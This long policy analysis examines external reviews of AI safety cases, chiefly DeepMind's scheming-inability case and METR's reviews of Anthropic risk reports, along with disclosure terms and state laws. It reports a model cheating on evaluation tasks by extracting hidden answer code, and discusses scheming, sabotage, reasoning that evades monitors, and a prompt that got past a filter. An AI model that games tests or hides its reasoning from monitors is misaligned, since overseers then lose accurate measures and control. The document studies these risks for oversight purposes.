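In a safety case published in 2025, DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but was not otherwise involved.

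Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety arguments. They split the case into claims, arguments and evidence, and looked for reasons to doubt each step. Two reviewers each examined one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's findings. The team also independently worked out how the model might come to cause harm, and developed three counter-arguments in the same structured form.

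DeepMind's argument has two main premises. A scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (a grasp of what it is and what situation it is in) and the stealth of a top human, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. DeepMind supported the second premise with tests on simpler stand-in tasks. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, and DeepMind does not need to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

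The most damaging objection is to the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind said it supported this with threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies.

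The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

In both cases, ordinary oversight let a disastrous change through even though nobody hid anything. DeepMind could reply that neither company meant any harm and that accidents are poor evidence about schemers, but that reply is weak because the premise is about what ordinary oversight prevents. The Knight Capital example is the weaker of the two because the company lost less than $500 million, while the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties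 from one incident.

If a model can cause severe harm without much stealth, tests showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro is not stealthy don't help, and the safety case depends entirely on its argument about situational awareness. That argument was also weakly supported. DeepMind cited two sources for the claim that a scheming model would need at least basic situational awareness, but the reviewers thought these sources supported at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

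The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. That is a reasonable view of a company's role, but without a definition the main claim is impossible to test. One reviewer might set the threshold at a hundred deaths and another at a million, and they could then disagree about whether the same results supported DeepMind's case.

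The scope was also unclear. DeepMind wrote that the safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and other software that can make a model more capable. It also did not explain what would make the safety case expire. This is a serious gap, because the argument relies on the model lacking situational awareness, an ability developers are working to increase since it makes models more useful.

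DeepMind may have unpublished documents that answer some of these questions. The reviewers did not have its hazard analysis or its description of the overall system, if these exist, so they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had overlooked a danger or left it out of the paper. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

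If DeepMind's work was only research, some of the objections are too demanding, since nobody expects a research paper to contain everything a nuclear licensee gives ONR. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, also helped to create Assurance 2.0, so it is no surprise that the team counted departures from the expected format as faults. But the objection about stealth is a good one whatever format DeepMind used.

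DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply or a revised safety case. The review came out in April 2026, about a year after the public began using the model and too late to affect its release. Even so, reviewers DeepMind had not commissioned found a weak premise in an argument about a leading AI model, which is what supporters of publication hope for. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they could do this only because DeepMind had published the argument and been unusually explicit about its structure.

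### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which explain how much danger it thinks its models pose and why. METR published five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Published | Danger reviewed | Unpublished evidence METR had | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, interviews | Agreed that the risk was low |
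| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, other material | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Additional internal material | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in newer models | Internal version of the report only | Agreed that the risk was low, but questioned the method |
| November 2026 | Newer models automating research | Private report, extensive internal data, interviews | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

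The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on far more evidence than the public had. METR asked Anthropic to complete a questionnaire about the assumptions the argument most depended on. It then followed up on particular answers, for example asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the questionnaire but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

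METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so people reading that reasoning would notice a misaligned plan. METR replied that a model might act on a simple harmful goal with almost no reasoning, and without writing the goal down. METR thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, and its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion fell only slightly.

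Any careful reader of the public report could have raised other objections without special access. For example, Anthropic had taken the fact that Opus 4 was easy to trick with malicious prompts as a sign that it was bad at complex tasks. METR pointed out that the two have very little to do with each other.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, so more than half of the original 23 were removed. METR attributes much of this to improvements in Anthropic's report. This is the clearest evidence so far that outside review improves AI safety cases. But the improvements were made privately, before either document was published, so they support confidential review at least as much as publication. Anthropic knew that METR would publish any remaining criticisms, which gave it a reason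 to address problems beforehand. American audit firms have a similar incentive, since they can avoid publicity by fixing a weakness within a year.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them small and clearly marked, and considered them reasonable because they covered technical details that could help competitors. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some withheld information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing used for training, but did not disclose the estimate itself.

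Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and gave METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and explained how its two reviews differed. In the second, METR summarised Anthropic's case as a study of eight ways a model might commit sabotage, backed by four general claims that suggest the risk is low. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version's content. Anthropic corrected the report quickly, and METR was right to publish both reviews, because someone who read only the revised report might not realise that the original had needed correcting.

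### The right conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR's most critical review, in May 2026, covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. Its evidence included a survey of staff who had used the model.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

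A small sample can miss a minority who disagree. If a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all 20 say no, up to 14 per cent of the whole staff might still say yes, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Those employees could be the most skilled users of the model, and their opinion would then be worth more than everyone else's.

Anthropic also made a mistake in summarising the survey by counting one person's missing answer as a no. In the example above, one blank among the 20 answers would raise the upper limit only to about 15 per cent, so a miscount of this size barely changes the statistics. It matters more if the person skipped the question because they weren't sure the answer was no. Anthropic should have caught such an elementary error before publishing, and the public probably couldn't have found it without seeing the individual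 answers.

METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked what might happen before AI fully automates research. An AI could double the speed of research while people still made the decisions, and the company could then reach dangerous models in half the time. This objection would apply even if the survey had been perfect.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It also relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not carry out research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

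That is a sensible way to estimate the risk in May, but it can't justify a decision Anthropic made in February. When Anthropic released the model, nobody could have known whether users would later report anything alarming. The lack of reports is also fairly weak evidence, because a company that had automated its research might well not disclose it. METR's tests are better evidence, but a developer that relies on its reviewer's tests to fill the gaps has not written an adequate safety case. METR could only publish its criticism and recommend better surveys, whereas ONR, under a permissioning regime, could have withheld consent until the licensee supplied the missing evidence.

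Anthropic again prepared corrections. METR reviewed the expected changes in a second, updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and still concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. METR recommended that readers use the original review, which covered the report as first submitted.

Of the published AI reviews, METR's May review is the best argument for publishing a reviewer's reasons. If METR had published only its verdict, the public would have learned that an independent expert agreed with Anthropic. That would have been true but very misleading, because METR had rejected most of what Anthropic offered as proof.

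By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research and discussed how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. METR's objection may have prompted these changes, but Claude was improving so quickly that Anthropic would probably have had to address the question anyway.

### Research speed in the public and private reports

METR reviewed two sections of the August report separately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method but kept all their conclusions. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a heading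 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers can't tell whether the company blocked other, more critical reviews.

Reviewers had much better access in the second review, on automated research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. The review took about six person-months, 50% more than the DeepMind review. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

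METR could compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the business consultant Markus Brinsa, describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

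The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, and readers of the public version would not have known that the figure was so close to two.

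Research on defensive writing would lead us to expect added caveats, since American companies that fear lawsuits add them to their public disclosures. Anthropic instead removed one, which made its public version more confident than its private one. The change affected only one sentence, and Anthropic may have wanted to keep the estimate from competitors. But it made the danger look a little further away, and the public found out because a reviewer had read both versions and could publish the comparison.

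The difference matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). She based this on METR's later findings about October, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's assessment of the July models.

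### Evidence that METR could not publish

METR published those later findings in a separate document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November, the same day as its review. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it said Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

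The remaining evidence is fairly weak by itself and centres on an index that combines the results of many AI tests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR's overall estimate was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and it relied partly on evidence that readers couldn't see. With only the index figures, a reader could reasonably argue that Anthropic had hardly sped up.

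METR did what it could to reduce the problem. It listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it had the right to disclose where a conclusion depended on something redacted. According to Brinsa, it also disclosed that its team was not unanimous. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than a redaction that hides a flawed step in an argument. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret, and it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

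Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If a rival learns how to build powerful AI faster, everyone may have less time to make it safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down, so it would be inconsistent for the company to publish advice on speeding up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and the same reason could be used to justify withholding almost any detailed evidence about how close the company is to automating its research. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

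In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions and publicly endorsed them. In November 2026, according to Brinsa, it reported Anthropic's reason for its redactions without endorsing it. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the first involved small cuts to Anthropic's own report and the second involved large cuts to METR's. Still, the public got the least evidence on the question where evidence was arguably most needed. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any assessment, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full version.

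METR's conclusion reached a large audience. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubling the day METR published it. But specialists who might check METR's work for those readers can't see most of the best evidence.

### Whether the reviews changed any decisions

None of these reviews is known to have changed a decision to release a model, and they could hardly have done so, because each covered models that the developer was already using or selling. METR's November review described models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. If Anthropic really was improving its models at twice the old rate, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks would have before. In Belgium, FANC's critics responded a month after the Tihange 2 reactor restarted, which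 was a shorter delay than that of the AI reviews.

METR also never concluded that the risk was high, so it never gave Anthropic a strong reason to withdraw a model. The models may have been safe enough, or METR may have been too lenient. Its written reasons suggest that it wasn't especially lenient, because a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that the company's evidence was inadequate or that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. But a reviewer's independence matters most when it disagrees with the company about the conclusion itself, and nobody has yet seen what happens when METR and Anthropic disagree in that way.

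Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer and can decline its requests for information. Anthropic could choose a friendlier reviewer next time, so a reviewer that wants to keep its access has a reason to be tactful. So far Anthropic has responded well to criticism, since it gave METR much more access in August than it had for the harsh review in May. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, can ask for an external review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should next time.

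The only identifiable benefit of these reviews has been better documents. Anthropic fixed many problems in its first report before publishing it and prepared corrections to two others within months. Better documents can lead to better decisions, but a company can also fix the wording of an argument without making its models safer. None of the published corrections is known to have led Anthropic to add a safeguard or limit how it used a model.

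These findings come from one review of DeepMind and five of Anthropic. Each Anthropic review covered only sabotage by Opus models or a single section of a longer report. Both companies volunteered for scrutiny that others have avoided, so their safety cases may well be better than average. The reviews don't show how a reluctant company would behave, or whether another reviewer would have found the same faults as METR.

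The choice of sections also limits what a reviewer can find. METR's May review of Anthropic's February report was highly critical, but it covered only the section on automated research, so METR had no occasion to check whether the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were on. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that these filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and it downgraded one of its February verdicts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

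## What reviewers of AI safety cases should publish

METR could reveal the difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports because Anthropic had let it read both and publish the comparison. Reviewers negotiate these rights with each developer, and the terms changed a good deal during 2026.

### Who controls publication now

In June METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the staff would check for secrets and leave the conclusions alone, and METR changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

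Anthropic gave up that kind of veto in October, when it brought six METR staff into its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions with reasons. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, Transluce and Apollo Research, have published many of the terms of their agreements.

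| | METR at OpenAI, June | METR at Anthropic, October | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has | Selected models, records and staff |
| Veto | Over conclusions based on non-public information | None | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | During OpenAI's approval | Only in agreed categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
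| Delay | Until OpenAI approved | None reported | Time for OpenAI to fix problems first |
| Payment | None | None for METR | None for Transluce, though OpenAI pays for computing |
| Right to say something is missing | None reported | Yes | Yes |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the three for readers, but they are not typical even at Anthropic. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes three levels of access in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. At the lowest, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. METR has the highest level, which still excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and, usually, the internal design of the models. METR can publish its opinion on whether a redaction was justified.

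OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term in the table, because a company's most capable model may be used only by its own staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes two terms that reduce this concern a little. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

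An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of something embarrassing. Apollo can, however, report each refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the deal.

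Apollo has already spoken publicly about the limits of its review. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models could act against users. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers had made a similar complaint about the whole programme, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's.

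Money is another source of influence. METR takes no payment, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, but neither exists yet. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

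### What the law makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played. The law doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator, or to publish the evaluator's own words if they do.

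Two other kinds of document go only to state officials: reports of any critical safety incident, normally due within 15 days, and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. California exempts both from its public records law, so outsiders learn least about the same internal models that Transluce can't discuss.

SB 53 has a sensible rule on redaction. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the full text for five years, so officials could check a suspicious redaction years later.

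New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the Californian law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident to officials. It also requires them to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Outsiders would learn very little from an audit certificate alone, so the law will help them much more if they can read the auditor's reasons.

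The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials far more information than it gives the public. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they send the European Commission's AI Office a full safety framework, a report on each model and, as far as confidentiality allows, any available reports from external evaluators. They promise to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

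These laws and the code set a minimum for what developers publish about themselves, but contracts still largely determine how much a reviewer can publish.

### The argument for publishing more, and for publishing less

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR makes a strong argument that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust the reviewers' honesty but not their interpretation. She observes that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A reviewer's verdict on such a question is a scientific judgement that other scientists should be able to check.

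Cotra expects developers to learn from each other this way. Competitors find it hard to exchange details privately, for social and legal reasons, so a company that wants to copy a rival's method of monitoring models mostly depends on public documents. Scientists outside the industry could also help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from building AI faster. It's also harder for a developer to hire a friendly reviewer if reviewers have to show their evidence.

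Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR may not be independent enough to rely on. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, but access is still voluntary. If the criticism is right, it is a reason to publish more evidence, because good evidence is convincing even when the reviewer has social ties to the company.

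A careful outsider who read only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have been too reassured. Anthropic had cut examples of worrying behaviour by models, and of how its monitoring had responded, but METR saw them. 春夏冬 reports that these examples convinced METR that the monitoring was weaker, and two ways of sabotaging safety research were riskier, than the public information suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

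The best argument for publishing less is that developers give access voluntarily and may show less to a reviewer who plans to publish everything. Suppose a safety case has ten serious faults. A reviewer who promises secrecy sees almost everything and finds six. If the reviewer plans to publish everything, the developer withholds some material, the reviewer finds only three faults, and outside readers find one more. The private review therefore finds two more faults than the public one.

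Whether publishing a review makes the model safer depends on how many faults the developer fixes. Suppose a private review finds six faults and a public one finds four. If the developer fixes half the faults in the private review, it would have to fix three quarters of those in the public review to do as well. Nobody has measured these rates for AI. Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May, which suggests that a willing company doesn't necessarily cooperate less after public criticism, but a less willing one might.

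Publication can also speed up a developer's rivals, which is why Anthropic made its redactions in November. A published test loses value if developers train their models to pass it. These are good reasons to withhold particular evidence, but they rarely justify withholding the conclusion or the fact that evidence is missing.

### Four ways to publish a review

A reviewer could publish only its verdict, or the verdict with its reasons and a list of what the developer removed. It could also publish the full review, including methods and data, beside the safety case. Or it could tell the developer its findings in private, then publish any problems that remain unfixed after a deadline. The table compares these options by how easily outsiders could challenge the review, how much pressure the reviewer would face to be lenient, how frankly staff would talk, and how much each option would cost.

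| | Outside challenge | Pressure to be lenient | Candour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Almost none | High, because nobody can see a weak reason | Good | Low |
| Verdict, reasons and list of redactions | Fairly good | Moderate | Fairly good | Moderate |
| Full review beside the safety case | Best | Low on the verdict, but the developer may fight over details | Worst | High |
| Private findings with a deadline | None until the deadline | High when deciding whether a fault is fixed | Good at first | Moderate, because the reviewer must retest |

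METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why reviewers should publish more than a verdict. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it threw those attempts out, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR thought none of these figures was a robust measurement, but it still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Someone who read only that judgement wouldn't know how uncertain the main measurement was.

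Reviewers have already made simple lists of redactions. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the missing material was details about a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He added that none of it affected the conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where its view of Anthropic's February report depended on non-public evidence.

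A better list would have an entry for each important redaction, giving the type of evidence removed, the developer's reason for removing it, the conclusion it supports, and whether it made the reviewer more or less worried. The last item is often the most useful to readers and usually reveals very little to competitors.

The full review gives outsiders the most information, but clearing it for publication takes time. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, it received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 follow-up questions. If an engineer and a lawyer each spent an hour checking whether each answer could be published, the answers alone would take more than 140 hours of staff time. Staff would probably also write shorter, more careful answers if they expected them to be published.

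The deadline works best for a flaw that somebody could exploit. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which follows the practice of computer security researchers, Transluce generally tells the developer about a security flaw first and publishes it within 60 days. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. Transluce decides case by case about behavioural problems such as flattery and deception, which often have no quick technical fix and are less useful to attackers. As with the American audit firms, a fault that the developer fixes in time might never become public. Reviewers should publish fixed faults too, so that readers can compare how many faults each developer had.

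Reviewers should therefore always publish at least their verdict, the reasons for it and a list of redactions. They should publish the rest unless the developer has a good reason to object, and use deadlines only for flaws that attackers could exploit. Engineers may be less candid because they could recognise their own doubts in the published reasons, but developers would find it much harder to present a reluctant approval as an enthusiastic one.

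### Timing, replies and a second reader

Outsiders can influence a release only if they can read the review beforehand. SB 53 lets a developer publish its own report on the day it releases the model, which leaves no time for objections. Even a review shortly before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

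A developer that delays a release loses sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a short verdict with reasons at least two weeks before release, and the full review within a month or two afterwards. But if anyone can download the model's weights, the full review should be published before release, because a developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people have.

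Regular reviews of whole companies would help with scrutiny of internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models with METR. METR wrote a private report for each developer and a public report that included only the non-public information the developers approved. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing. A periodic review can still miss a dangerous model that a company starts using the week after the review ends, so it works best alongside reviews of particular models.

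A developer should also have to answer in writing. For each numbered finding, it could either accept the finding and say what it will do and by when, or explain why it disagrees. ONR tracks the open issues at Sizewell C similarly. Google DeepMind's reviewers, by contrast, appear never to have received a public answer to their main objection. Lawyers would probably make some replies bland, but even "we reject this finding" gives outsiders a position to test. The developer should have a fixed time to reply, perhaps 30 days, so that it can't delay the review by staying silent.

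The developer generally makes the final decision about what to redact. OpenAI's assessors can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's governance. A second reviewer, cleared to see the redacted text, could settle disputes more convincingly. That reviewer would only check whether each redaction fits the agreed reasons and whether removing the text makes the public version misleading. This might take two weeks, compared with the six person-months METR spent on its largest review.

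The main objection is that every additional reader could leak something. Reviewers already have ways to limit this risk. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. A second reader would still add some risk, so having one is worthwhile only when the redacted material supports an important conclusion. Anthropic's removal of most of METR's best evidence in November would clearly qualify.

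### One review with five findings

Suppose a reviewer examines the safety case for a model that a company began selling last month, and makes five findings.

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| The company saw no sabotage in 300 test runs and claims that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Publish |
| Its estimate of how much AI speeds up its research depends on figures for an unreleased model | Summarise |
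| A single prompt gets past the filter against cyberattacks | Delay for up to 60 days |
| With certain questions, the model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious | Withhold the questions and answers |
| An employee says managers cut a two-week safety test to five days, and the records agree | Publish, without identifying the employee |

The first finding contains no secrets, and anyone can check it. If the model sabotaged 1 run in 100, the company would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no sabotage in 300 runs. It would need about 3,000 clean runs to support its claim with 95 per cent confidence. Publishing the calculation might also stop other developers from making the same mistake.

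Rivals could learn from the figures behind the second finding, so the reviewer should give a range and describe the type of evidence. "Between 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast, based mainly on unpublished data" is much more informative than "significantly faster". A second reviewer should check this finding in particular, because readers have to take the range on trust.

When a reviewer finds that a filter fails, it should delay publishing the details, but announce straight away that it is holding back one serious finding and give a publication date. Otherwise, if the rest of the review is favourable, readers will think the model safer than the reviewer does. Attackers will learn from the announcement that a weakness exists, but not where it is. When the company reports a fix, the reviewer should test it with similar prompts that the company hasn't seen, because the company could have blocked only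 the original prompt and left the weakness in place. Transluce keeps back some of its attack prompts for this reason.

For the pathogen, no deadline would make the details safe to publish. The reviewer should give them only to the company and the responsible officials. Once the company has fixed the problem, the reviewer can report that the biological safeguards failed a test, without describing the questions. If the company refuses to fix it, the reviewer should still keep the details secret, but it should report the failure and change its favourable verdict.

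Reporting the shortened test could identify the employee who mentioned it, because only a few people may have known. The reviewer can publish the planned and actual length from the records without mentioning the conversation. Under its terms at OpenAI, Apollo might have been able to publish a finding like this without the company's confirmation, because it would have established the fact independently. With only the employee's account, it would have needed OpenAI's confirmation. Reviewers who hear something important in an interview should therefore look for a document that shows the same thing.

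### Legal exposure and candid disclosure

Investigators can also obtain candid documents. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

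The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Roughly, a company deceives its customers if it says or omits something that matters to what they buy and is likely to mislead a reasonable person. An investigator would compare a developer's public safety claims with what its staff and reviewers wrote in private. If the company had told customers that the risk was low while reviewers confidentially judged its evidence inadequate, their review could be used against it.

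Secrecy therefore protects a developer from its readers much better than from the government. Publishing a criticism may even reduce the risk of a deception case, because the company can show that it told customers about the weakness. Some legal risk would remain, because someone harmed by the model could use the same document to argue that the company knew about a fault and did nothing.

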